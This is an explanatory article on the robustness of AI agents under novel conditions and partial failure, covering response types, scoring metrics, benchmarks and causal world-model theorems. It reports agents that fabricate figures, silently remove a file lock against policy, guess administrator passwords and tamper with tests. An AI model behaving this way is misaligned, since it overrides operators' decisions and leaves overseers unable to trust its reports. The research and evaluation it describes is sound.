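# Robustness of agents: behaviour in novel environments and after partial failure

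## What it means for an agent to be robust

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, over several steps, to reach a goal. A robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse is an agent, and so is a program that reads a customer's email, looks up the order and issues a refund. An agent is robust if it keeps behaving sensibly when its surroundings change in a way nobody prepared it for, or when part of it stops working. Roboticists wanted this quality in the 1980s. It now matters for software too, because companies let programs built on large language models (systems that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text) change files, query databases and spend money.

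### Parts and design conditions

An agent's architecture is its parts and how they connect. In a robot, the parts include cameras, motors and processors. In a language-model agent, the parts are the model and the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. In each turn of the loop, the model outputs an action, such as a search for last week's invoices. The scaffold runs the search and returns the result, and the model then selects the next action. (In older software engineering usage, scaffolding means programs and files that help developers build and test a product but are not included in the finished version (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017).) Some architectures also contain a world model, which is the agent's internal knowledge of how its environment responds to actions and changes.

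Suppose a company runs an agent that writes a sales report every Monday. The agent uses a search tool to find last week's sales records, adds up the figures, writes a summary and saves it in a shared folder, where the sales team expects it. An agent's design conditions are the environment and working parts that its designers expected it to have. For this agent, they include a folder it can save files to and a working search tool. One Monday the agent tries to save the report and gets a "permission denied" error. Somebody has made the folder read-only, so the agent can open the files in it but cannot add new ones. The following Monday the search tool also stops working.

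### Brooks's requirement for mobile robots

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early description of robustness in agents. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) lists robustness as one of four requirements for an autonomous robot's control system. When some sensors fail, the robot should rely on those that still work. When the environment changes drastically, it should keep up "some modicum of sensible behavior" and not "sit in shock" or wander aimlessly. Ideally, it should also keep working when parts of its processor develop faults. The journal version (Brooks, 1986) repeats this passage almost word for word. Both versions add that recovery should be quick and that a failing sensor may give wrong readings or none at all.

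Brooks found that earlier work on robustness had dealt almost entirely with sensors. One researcher had combined sonar and infrared rangefinders so that when one failed, the other still gave useful distances, but hardly anyone had tried to make a robot's behaviour or its processor robust. An existing control language let the programmer write a handler for each plausible kind of unexpected event, but this helps only with events somebody anticipated, and a drastic change in the environment may well not be among them. Brooks's remedy was a layered control system in which the lower layers keep working when a higher one produces nothing in time.

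His requirement covers two departures from design conditions. Novelty is a change in the environment that nobody prepared the agent for or told it about, like the locked folder. Impairment is the partial failure of the agent's own components, tools or data feeds, like the dead search tool. The main reason to distinguish them is that they need different remedies. A second search tool would let the Monday agent keep searching during an outage, but a second copy of its file-saving tool would not help with the folder, because both copies would be locked out.

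The border between novelty and partial failure is not always sharp. Brooks noticed that sensors sometimes disagree because one is working outside its "domain of applicability". A camera facing a low sun, for instance, is intact but gives useless pictures. The cause lies in the surroundings, so this is novelty, though it may look just like a broken part to the software that reads the camera. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) draw the line differently in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, classing a denied file permission as a tool fault, alongside timeouts and locked databases.

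### Sensible responses and their opposites

Brooks did not define "sensible". When an agent cannot fully succeed, four responses count as sensible, and at least four mistakes are common.

| Response | The folder is read-only | The search tool is down |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensible** | | |
| Finishing by another route | Saves the report in another folder it may use and tells the team where | Reads the same records from the sales database |
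| Doing part and saying so | Sends the headline figures and says that the full report is not in the folder | Reports on the regions it already has and names the missing ones |
| Asking for help | Asks the folder's owner for access | Asks a colleague for the records |
| Stopping safely | Changes nothing and gives the reason | Sends no figures and gives the reason |
| **Not sensible** | | |
| Freezing | Halts without a message | Gives up at the first error, though the database works |
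| Looping | Attempts the same save all morning | Repeats the same query all morning |
| False report | Announces that the report is in the folder | Makes up the figures |
| Harmful workaround | Removes the folder's protection without asking | Uses somebody else's password to get at the records |

The right response depends on the fault. Retrying can get past a transient fault, such as a server that is busy for a few seconds, but not a permanent one. Kaynar and colleagues instruct a second model, which supervises their agents, that an agent should retry once or twice after a timeout and then switch or report, but should not retry after a refusal. If no other path exists, the correct outcome is an honest account of what failed, and the worst is inventing the missing data. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes Bench2Robust, a benchmark that calls for similar judgement because some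 of its tool failures need a retry, some need an equivalent tool, and some leave no path at all.

Even a retry can do damage, because a tool sometimes returns an error after doing its work. If the Monday agent emails its report, gets a timeout and sends it again, the sales team receives two copies. Repeating a payment this way costs money. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore recommends that an agent check the actual state (here, the outbox) before it tries again.

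Freezing and looping waste time, but someone eventually notices that there is no report. A false report is worse because it hides the problem. It is a form of silent failure, which is a wrong or incomplete outcome that the agent reports as success or does not report, and which can happen without any visible error. In an example from Kaynar and colleagues, a tool returned only half the rows of a file, and the agent gave the revenue "across all rows" as $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. A reader would have had no reason to doubt the answer. Goal drift is a subtler version, in which the agent answers a different question without saying so, for example by totalling the previous week's sales because it still has those records.

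Workarounds are harder to judge, since the same act can be a repair or a violation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran into a read-only file in a project whose instructions included a policy on protected files. The agent recognised the lock, removed it, edited the file and never mentioned the removal. The audit rated this "severe". By the paper's standard, a well-behaved agent tells the user about the block and waits, and waiting counts as the desired behaviour, not as an unfinished task.

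Unlocking a file can count as recovery if the agent has the authority to do it. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from unlocking files in their experiments. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy on tasks with a locked file rose from 9.7 percent to 81.9 percent. But a lock may be an administrator's mistake or an instruction to leave the folder alone, and the agent can't tell which from a "permission denied" error. Asking takes time, but an agent that wrongly assumes the lock is a mistake overrides someone's deliberate decision.

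The scaffold is probably partly responsible for bad workarounds, because without a tool for reporting a block and handing the task back, an agent that ought to stop has no accepted way to do so. The coding agents in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) sometimes guessed administrator passwords or tampered with tests, and the worst model did so in 18 percent of its runs. In the matched runs with a permanent barrier, the agents did this only after gathering enough evidence that the legitimate routes were blocked. Adding such a tool largely stopped these workarounds.

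### Robustness and its neighbours

The standards bodies ANSI and IEEE define robustness as the degree to which software "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Shahrokni and Feldt (2013) start from this definition in their review of research on software robustness, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary still includes it. The word "correctly" makes the definition a problem for agents. If the correct result is a report in a shared folder, no honest agent can function correctly while the folder is locked, and the definition gives no reason to prefer an agent that asks for help over one that makes things up.

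Other definitions are stricter. arc42, a reference site on software quality, quotes an ISO standard under which a robust AI system keeps up its functional correctness "under any circumstances". Two of the three definitions in *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), from the systems engineering reference SEBoK, describe resistance to any loss of capability. The computer scientist Gerald Jay Sussman comes closer to Brooks. *Robustness* (Kazman, Bianco and colleagues, 2021) reports that he wanted "acceptable behavior" in more situations than the designers had anticipated, and that he argued that the usual discipline of proving software correct against a formal specification makes it more brittle. The weakness of this view is that someone has to decide what counts as "acceptable". Kazman and colleagues concede that such general definitions contain no test of whether a system meets them, so they use concrete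 scenarios. In a scenario for the Monday agent, the folder might become read-only during a save, and the agent would inform the owner within a minute and leave the permissions alone.

Accuracy is the share of tasks that an agent gets right. Reliability, in *ISO 25010*, means performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified time. An agent that has delivered its report every Monday for two years is reliable in this sense, but a writable folder was always one of the conditions, so its record is little evidence of how it would behave without one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly. It divides reliability into four dimensions that are independent of raw capability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness concerns whether a system will "degrade gracefully or fail abruptly"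 when conditions depart from normal.

Fault tolerance is narrower than robustness because it covers impairment but not novelty. A fault-tolerant system works as intended despite faults in its hardware or software. If a backup search tool took over and the sales team never noticed, the Monday agent would be fault-tolerant, but it could still fail on the locked folder. Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually as conditions worsen. Engineers have related terms for single failures, which ISO/IEC/IEEE illustrate with traffic lights. A light that keeps alternating between red and green after its yellow lamp fails is "fail soft" because it still does part of its job. A light that switches to blinking red in every direction is "fail safe". For an agent, failing soft means doing part of the task, and failing safe means stopping safely.

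Resistance to attack is a separate property because attackers, unlike accidental faults, deliberately target an agent's weakest point. The Monday agent might handle every accidental outage well and still obey a forged notice to save its reports on a stranger's server. Rabanser and colleagues likewise confine their tests to natural variation and incidental faults.

### Design conditions in writing: the operational design domain

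Makers of driverless cars define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) says an ODD contains conditions such as weather and other environmental limits, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. The ISO entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system that drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, on well-kept roads with good lane markings and no construction. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* describes a separate standard with a common format for listing these conditions.

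Safety guidance from the University of York requires the car to operate safely within its written operating conditions and to detect when those conditions no longer hold. The car must then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. These are two of the sensible responses described above, asking for help and stopping safely.

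A similar document for the Monday agent could state that the folder accepts new files, that the search tool answers within thirty seconds and that each sale has one row. The agent could check all this before starting work. But the document can list only conditions that somebody thought of, so it would miss a change in currency. An ODD also mainly covers a car's surroundings, whereas design conditions include the agent's own working parts. At level 5, the highest level of driving automation, the domain is by definition unlimited, so the car has no written boundary to monitor. It would presumably still meet situations that its engineers had not foreseen.

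### Why familiar tests cannot show any of this

Before release, the company could test two versions of the Monday agent on 500 past weeks' worth of records from its various branches, with the folder writable and the search tool up, and find that each succeeds 475 times, or 95 percent. But when the folder locks, the first version tells its owner and waits, while the second says it has saved the report. The 500 runs could not have revealed this difference, and another 5,000 of the same kind would not either, because the versions differ only in a situation the tests never included.

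A few unusual cases in the sample hardly change this. If the folder locks in one run out of a thousand, a test of 500 runs has about a 61 percent chance of containing no such run. One such run would change the score by 0.2 percentage points.

Pass-or-fail grading also hides important differences in how agents behave. If the test checks only whether the report is in the folder, the agent that waits for permission and the one that lies both fail, while the agent that removes the folder's protection passes. Rabanser and colleagues object to plain success rates on similar grounds, because such rates count a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file.

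Kaynar and colleagues reviewed eight popular benchmarks for language-model agents, including SWE-bench (software repair) and WebArena (tasks on websites), and found none that controls which fault occurs, how long it lasts and whether the agent has another way to complete the task. To see how an agent copes, testers have to change its environment themselves or use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure to observe the response. They can then divide the agent's success rate under the changed conditions by its baseline success, the share of tasks it completes in familiar conditions with everything working. The result is the agent's retained share.

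## Scoring robustness separately from accuracy

The retained share is only one way to score a robustness test, and other scores can rank the same agents differently. Suppose a tester gives three agents 100 tasks in familiar conditions, and then the same tasks with a faulty search tool. Agent A completes 95 tasks and then 57. Agent B completes 60 and then 54. Agent C completes 10 both times.

### Three agents and one fault

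Let *b* be an agent's baseline success and *s* its success with the fault.

| Score | Formula | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline success | *b* | 95 | 60 | 10 | How much gets done on a normal day? |
| Success under changed conditions | *s* | 57 | 54 | 10 | How much gets done while the fault lasts? |
| Drop, in percentage points | *b* − *s* | 38 | 6 | 0 | How much work does the fault cost? |
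| Retained share | *s* ÷ *b* | 60% | 90% | 100% | What fraction of its usual work does the agent keep up? |

A has the highest success rate both with and without the fault, but also the largest drop and the smallest retained share. C has the smallest drop and the largest retained share, although it fails 90 tasks out of 100 whether or not the tool works. A company that only wants the most tasks done should choose A, however often the tool fails. An engineer who wants to know which design copes with a faulty tool would learn more from B.

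The drop and the retained share agree here, but they can disagree. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier language models as agents on two benchmarks. It perturbed the tasks by making small controlled changes, such as removing a detail from the user's request or giving a tool a false description. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a benchmark of work with software tools. The drop is larger on APEX-Agents (15.3 points against 6.6), but the relative loss is larger on Toolathlon (26.4 percent against 21.8).

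Xu and colleagues divide by the baseline score so that weak models don't look robust just because their scores have little room to fall. This only partly solves the problem. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 went from 40 to 39, retaining 97.5 percent of its score, the highest share of the ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88 to 47, retaining about 53 percent, the lowest share, but it still scored higher than Kimi-K3 on the perturbed tasks.

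A low baseline also makes the retained share unstable. Qwen3.8-Max solved three of 25 Toolathlon tasks (12 percent) in the clean run and scored 7.1 percent after the changes, so its retained share was 59 percent. If it had solved one more task in the clean run, that share would have been 44 percent. It is therefore safer to publish *b* and *s* next to any ratio of the two.

### Several faults, and faults that get worse

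Real deployments have more than one kind of fault. Suppose the tester also tries a slow network and a spreadsheet with renamed columns. Under the three faults, A completes 57, 90 and 30 tasks, while B completes 54, 56 and 49. A has the better average (59 against 53), but B has the better worst case (49 against 30).

The plain average treats all three faults as equally common, so a tester who knows how often each one occurs should weight them accordingly. The worst-case score is more useful when a single failure could do serious damage. However, this score can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds faults, so one agent's worst case over three faults is not comparable with another's over thirty.

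A stricter version counts only the tasks that an agent completes under every fault. B's strict score could be anywhere from 0 to 49, depending on how much the sets of tasks behind its three scores overlap. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) applies this idea to language models that answer reworded questions. Average accuracy over the rewordings stayed close to accuracy on the original questions, but the share of questions that a model got right in every wording was clearly lower, because some answers changed between right and wrong with the wording. The gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear.

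Faults also vary in severity. A tester can plot success *s*(*x*) against severity *x*, from no fault to some maximum *m*, and compute the area under the curve. Dividing the area by *m* gives the average height of the curve:

(1/*m*) × ∫₀ᵐ *s*(*x*) d*x*

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) reports results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. An ordinary agent succeeded 87.6 percent of the time without added noise, 84.8 percent at noise level 0.10, 79.8 percent at 0.15 and 65.0 percent at 0.20. The curve of success rate against noise level has an average height of about 82 percent over the full range. If the tests had ended at 0.10, the average would have been about 87 percent, and the agent would have looked almost immune to noise.

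So the area depends on where the tester stops, and it doesn't show the shape of the curve. The ordinary agent lost about 8 points over the first three-quarters of the range and 15 over the last quarter. Another agent could lose the same area in a steady decline, which would be graceful degradation. The curve is more informative than the area, so *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robot benchmark, gives model-normalised scores at three levels of severity.

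### Is a perturbed test just a harder test?

A sceptic could argue that a separate robustness score adds little, because a broken tool merely makes a task harder and better agents do better on hard tasks. The robustness ranking would then mostly repeat the accuracy ranking. The classic evidence for this view comes from image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to modern neural networks. They tested each one on new pictures from the same source as its training pictures and on pictures from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a re-creation of it, the line explained 99.7 percent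 of the variation (R² = 0.997). For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. Larger models, longer training and more data of the same kind moved models along the line.

The line is straight only after each accuracy is transformed. Miller and colleagues use the probit function, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. They do this because equal gains in accuracy are not equally hard. Going from 95 to 99 percent removes four-fifths of a model's errors, whereas going from 50 to 54 percent removes less than a tenth.

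Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. In one task, models looked for tumours in tissue slides and were also tested on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95 percent accurate on familiar slides ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new ones. Accuracy on familiar slides was nearly useless for predicting these results, even though all the models were doing the same job.

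A year earlier, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had built a score around this pattern. They call it effective robustness, and it subtracts what baseline accuracy already predicts:

effective robustness = *s* − β(*b*)

Here β(*b*) is the success that an ordinary model with baseline *b* would have under the changed conditions. β comes from plotting the two accuracies of 78 models with no special robustness training and fitting a line on a similarly stretched scale. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

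Suppose many ordinary agents have taken the faulty-tool test, and the line fitted to their results predicts 76 successes for an agent with a baseline of 95, 29 for a baseline of 60 and 5 for a baseline of 10. Then A's effective robustness is 57 − 76 = −19, B's is 54 − 29 = +25 and C's is 10 − 5 = +5. This ranks the agents B, C, A, an order that none of the earlier scores produced. Effective robustness measures whether an agent does better than its baseline predicts, rather than how much it loses.

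By this score, most techniques for making classifiers robust did little against natural changes in the pictures. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that didn't help consistently. One such model gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly below zero.

Effective robustness can also rise while a model's accuracy on the same test falls. Classifiers trained to resist malicious changes to pictures gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test with neighbouring video frames. But one group of them lost an average of 8.5 points of accuracy on that test, compared with the models they were derived from. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful technique should raise both effective robustness and accuracy under the changed conditions.

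### Does the line hold for agents?

The pattern in image classifiers might not carry over to agents, because a classifier makes one guess per picture, whereas an agent takes many steps and can notice a problem, try another route or make things worse. Two studies from 2026 include enough agents for a rough check.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models with confusing user messages and with unreliable tools. On τ²-bench, where agents help simulated customers, it reports results for 25 model settings. Success rates with normal and unreliable tools have a correlation of about 0.92, so the first largely predicts the second. But some models differ noticeably from the prediction. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 57 percent of tasks with unreliable tools, while a straight line fitted to the results predicts 48 percent. Qwen3-Max with reasoning switched on succeeded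 on 56 percent, while the line predicts 63 percent. It therefore scored slightly below o3 with unreliable tools, although it scored 87 percent with normal tools and o3 scored 70 percent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, because reasoning models had lower robustness scores than other models in most of their scenarios. The reverse was true with unreliable tools on τ²-bench, where the reasoning models kept an average of 69 percent of their baseline and the others kept 62 percent.

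Across the ten models in AgentPerturb, the correlation between clean and perturbed scores is about 0.97 on Toolathlon but only about 0.71 on APEX-Agents. The Toolathlon figure is close to what Miller and colleagues found with images. Most of the mismatch between clean and perturbed scores on APEX-Agents comes from cases like DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash. These two models are one point apart on a general capability index and had clean scores of 84 and 88, but V4-Pro lost 4.4 percent of its score under perturbation and V4-Flash lost 46.6 percent.

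Xu and colleagues also compared relative loss with the capability index. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. The models' robustness ranking on one benchmark barely predicted their ranking on the other. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that reliability does not rise uniformly with capability.

The sceptic is probably about half right, because baseline success is a good first guess at success under changed conditions. A study that reports only success under changed conditions may therefore be measuring little besides baseline success. But the guess can be off by 30 points for a particular agent, and only running the test can show which agents those are. Ten models and 25 tasks per benchmark are also too few to establish when this relationship holds.

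### Unit tests in a simulated kitchen

The evidence against the sceptic's view would be stronger if a single change to an agent raised its robustness and lowered its ordinary performance. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) found such a case in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, which studied agents that play a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for points. The agents learned by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning) alongside simulated human partners.

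Testers usually judge such agents by average reward, the points they earn over many games. Rare situations hardly affect this average, so Knott and colleagues borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where programmers check one specific behaviour at a time. Each of their tests puts the agent in an unusual situation with a time limit:

- Plates and onions clutter the counters, and the agent should play on as normal.
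- The partner is carrying soup and will not give way, so the agent should step aside.
- The partner has stopped moving, so the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

Deciding what counts as a pass was the hard part. Knott and colleagues narrowed each situation until the right move would be obvious to a person, and discarded the few that stayed ambiguous. For example, the agent should fetch an onion if its partner is holding a dish, but if the partner is holding nothing, either object could be right, which makes a poor test. They also varied the starting positions, since a trained agent's behaviour can change with details that should not matter.

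An agent built around a human-designed planner served as a check on the tests. It passed 86 percent of the tests with unusual kitchens, 95 percent of those with awkward partners, and 75 percent of those meant to need memory. None of the trained agents scored above 65 percent.

They then compared the unit tests with average reward from games with 20 simulated partners not used in training. The two measures differed most clearly on "diverse starts", a method that begins each training game from a moment in a recorded game between two people. It noticeably raised unit-test scores, but average reward stayed the same for agents trained with one type of partner and fell for agents trained with another. A developer who looked only at average reward would have seen no reason to keep the method.

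In another comparison, training with a mixture of partner types raised average reward but left test scores about the same. This is probably because the 20 partners used to measure reward were the same kind of mixture, so the reward partly measured how familiar the agent was with those types of partners. The two measures sometimes agreed. For example, training with a group of partners that imitated human play, instead of just one, improved both.

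This is good evidence that average performance and robustness can diverge, because greater general skill cannot explain a rise in one and a fall in the other. It is weaker evidence for using diverse starts, because Knott and colleagues tested one simple game with four kitchen layouts, and in one layout diverse starts made some agents worse with awkward partners. They also chose the test situations by hand, so an agent with a perfect score could still fail in situations they had not thought of.

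### Failures that no agent could avoid

A fault can make a task impossible. If the Monday agent's sales records exist in only one place and that server is down, no agent can produce the figures, so a missing report isn't evidence about the agent's design. Including such tasks lowers every agent's score and can distort comparisons between agents.

In the earlier example, suppose the faulty search tool makes 35 of the 100 tasks impossible and that A had solved 62 of the remaining 65 in familiar conditions. All of its 57 successes must be among those 65 tasks, so its retained share is 57 ÷ 62, or 92 percent, rather than 60 percent. The tester has to remove the impossible tasks from the baseline as well as from the changed test, or the ratio compares two different sets of tasks.

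Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, automated this check with a tool called AIProbe. It works in three steps:

1. AIProbe generates thousands of versions of an environment, with different layouts, starting points and goals, spread evenly over the possible settings.
2. A separate planner searches for a sequence of actions that completes each task safely. It can use the same actions as the agent and try them in the simulator, but it has no access to the agent's own model or training.
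3. The agent attempts the tasks. If it fails where the planner found a solution, AIProbe records an agent error. If the planner finds that no solution exists, AIProbe records an environment error.

The difference was large in Lava, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without stepping on lava. Of 10,000 generated tasks, about 6,815 had no safe route. The standard agent solved every task that could be solved, but its raw success rate would have been about 32 percent. Mehta and colleagues also ran an agent whose model left out the lava. It failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable tasks, which gives it a success rate of 33 percent on solvable tasks and 10 percent on all tasks.

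AIProbe depends on the planner finishing its search. In the game Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, so we don't know whether those tasks were possible. The planner also could not handle a simulated two-legged walking robot, because the same actions did not always have the same result. AIProbe therefore could not determine how many of the robot's roughly 7,900 failures were caused by the robot's own behaviour.

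Exhaustive search is even less practical for an agent that writes emails and edits databases. Studies of language-model agents therefore try to make only changes that leave the task solvable. Wang and colleagues restrict their noise so that a valid solution always remains. Xu and colleagues have a second language model check that each altered task keeps its original goal and at least one way to succeed. This check is weaker than AIProbe's method, because a model can wrongly approve an impossible task, whereas a planner's solution proves that the task is possible. Proof takes less work when many agents take the same test, since one agent succeeding without cheating shows that the task was possible.

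Scoring has to allow for the fact that an agent sometimes can't proceed without asking for help. In one of the tasks from Xu and colleagues, the agent must value a company acquisition, but the notes it inherits lack a figure needed for the calculation. The agent passes only if it requests the missing figure from a simulated user and then reaches the right answer, and it gets no credit for guessing a plausible number.

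If the agent cannot get help either, it should also earn credit for stopping and saying honestly that it cannot finish. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an AI system is behaving reliably when it detects a gap in its reasoning and abstains or refers the case to a person. Under that rule, impossible tasks become useful again as a test of honesty. Results on these tasks need a separate score, however, because an agent that refused every task would get full marks on the impossible ones and complete none of the rest.

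## Theorems about what a robust agent must know

Scores measure how well an agent copes with a change, but not why. An agent may cope well because it knows how its surroundings work and can figure out what to do when they change. Since 2024, researchers have proved several versions of the stronger claim that any agent must have such knowledge, whatever its design, if it copes well with enough different situations.

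The idea goes back to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that this is much weaker than the claim people often take from it, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. A regulator can respond in a fixed way by doing the same thing in every state, which requires no knowledge of the system.

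### A decision drawn as a causal diagram

Richens and Everitt replaced this with a more precise theorem. They draw the agent's task as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, and another is the utility, a number that measures how well things turn out. The remaining nodes are chance variables, which describe the environment.

Suppose the Monday agent must decide on Sunday night whether to send its report automatically the next morning or hold it for a person to check. Sending earns 10 points if the sales records are complete and loses 10 if they aren't. Holding earns nothing. Branches sometimes close early on Fridays, giving staff less time to upload their records. One arrow runs from early closing to complete records, and another from complete records to the utility. A third runs from the decision to the utility, but none runs from the decision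 to the records, because the agent's choice doesn't affect them. Richens and Everitt assume throughout that the decision has no effect on the environment. They also assume that no single action is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore its surroundings.

A change in the environment is an intervention on one or more chance variables. The simplest kind fixes a variable at some value, as when management orders every branch to close early. Other interventions shift a variable by a set amount or add noise to it. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Past data might show that branches that close early tend to have incomplete records, but managers may be closing early because the upload system has already failed. In that case, ordering branches to close early would not make their records incomplete.

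The agent's regret, δ, is the best achievable average utility minus the agent's own average. If the best choice earns 6 points on average and the agent earns 5, its regret is 1.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of such interventions, its choices determine the whole causal diagram leading to the utility, including all the probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate diagram, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model contains enough information to find a good action after any of these interventions. The theorem has exceptions only when the numbers are finely balanced, for example when a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

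### Finding the point where the agent switches

The proof gives a procedure for questioning an agent. In the Monday example, suppose a tester knows the point values, sees only the agent's choices, and wants to find *p*, the probability that the records are complete when the branches close early.

1. The tester tells the agent that the branches will close early. The agent sends the report.
2. The tester tells the agent that the branches will close early and that somebody will also block the uploads, so the records will certainly be incomplete. The agent holds the report.
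3. The tester mixes the two. With probability *q* the branches only close early, and otherwise somebody blocks the uploads as well. The tester tells the agent *q*, tries many values and notes where the agent switches from holding to sending.

Under the mixture, the records are complete with probability *qp*. Sending earns an average of 10*qp* − 10(1 − *qp*), or 20*qp* − 10, which is better than nothing when *qp* is above one half. An agent with no regret therefore switches at

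*q* = 1 / (2*p*)

If it switches at 0.625, then *p* is 0.8. The tester has learned a fact about the sales records without looking at any.

The tester can then repeat the procedure with the branches ordered to keep normal hours. If the agent now switches at about 0.526, the records are complete 95 percent of the time, so early closing is a cause of missing records. Finally, the tester leaves the opening hours alone. If the agent switches at about 0.543, the records are complete 92 percent of the time overall, which is possible only if the branches close early on one Friday in five. The full proof works backwards through the diagram in this way, from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the same intuition in plain language.

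An agent with up to 1 point of regret could switch at any value of *q* between 0.5625 and 0.6875, so the tester's estimate of *p* could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. With normal hours, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.86 to 1. These ranges overlap, so the tester might miss the effect of early closing. This is why the approximate diagram can lack weak causal links. At 6 points of regret, the agent could hold the report at every value of *q*, and the tester would learn nothing about *p* from its choices.

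### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to agents with low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, including variables they never observe. Probably no real agent comes close to this in a complicated environment. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer kinds of change would require a less complete model, but they don't prove how much less.

The theorem is easier to apply in reverse, as the claim that an agent lacking an important causal fact must do badly after some change. If the training data show only that early closing and missing records go together, more Fridays of the same kind will not generally reveal which causes the other. No training method can then guarantee good decisions after every change without more data or further assumptions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had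 a treatment. The doctor can't relearn the job by making random decisions and watching the results, so good decisions depend on knowing how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed, but in novel environments it usually isn't. Richens and Everitt argue that unannounced changes require at least as much knowledge, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the message. The logic is sound, but "coping" here means doing nearly as well as an agent that knows what has changed, which may be impossible. The Monday agent should hold the report when *q* is 0.3 and send it when *q* is 0.9. If nobody tells it *q*, it can't distinguish these two cases on Sunday night, however much causal knowledge it has. The theorem therefore sets a minimum on the knowledge needed to handle unannounced changes,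 but doesn't address how an agent could notice them.

### New goals and new environments

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, and a goal can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

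Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. (Here δ is a relative shortfall, not a number of points.) Its choices then determine the probability *P* of each transition between states with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a button that opens a door half the time, if δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points when *n* is 101 and 2.4 points when *n* is 1,001. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still "know" the probability to within about 7 points if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps.

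The proof again uses a switching point. The robot could be given a goal that it can meet either by turning left and then having the door open at most *k* times in 100 presses, or by turning right and then having it open more than *k* times. A good agent turns right when *k* is small and left when *k* is large. If it switches near *k* = 50, we can infer that the door opens about half the time.

This requirement does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even when its choices can't be used to infer useful bounds on the transition probabilities. For one-step goals, the agent only needs to rank the available actions.

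They also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered model still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a warehouse robot works beside a conveyor belt with a warning lamp, and the lamp is always on when the belt is stopped. To plan for any goal, the robot needs to know only how likely each combination of belt and lamp states is after each action. These probabilities generally don't show whether the stopped belt turns on the lamp or the lamp's circuit stops the belt. If an electrician forces the lamp off while the belt is stopped, the belt stays still in the first case but starts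 moving in the second. A robot that could achieve every goal in the old environment may not know which to expect.

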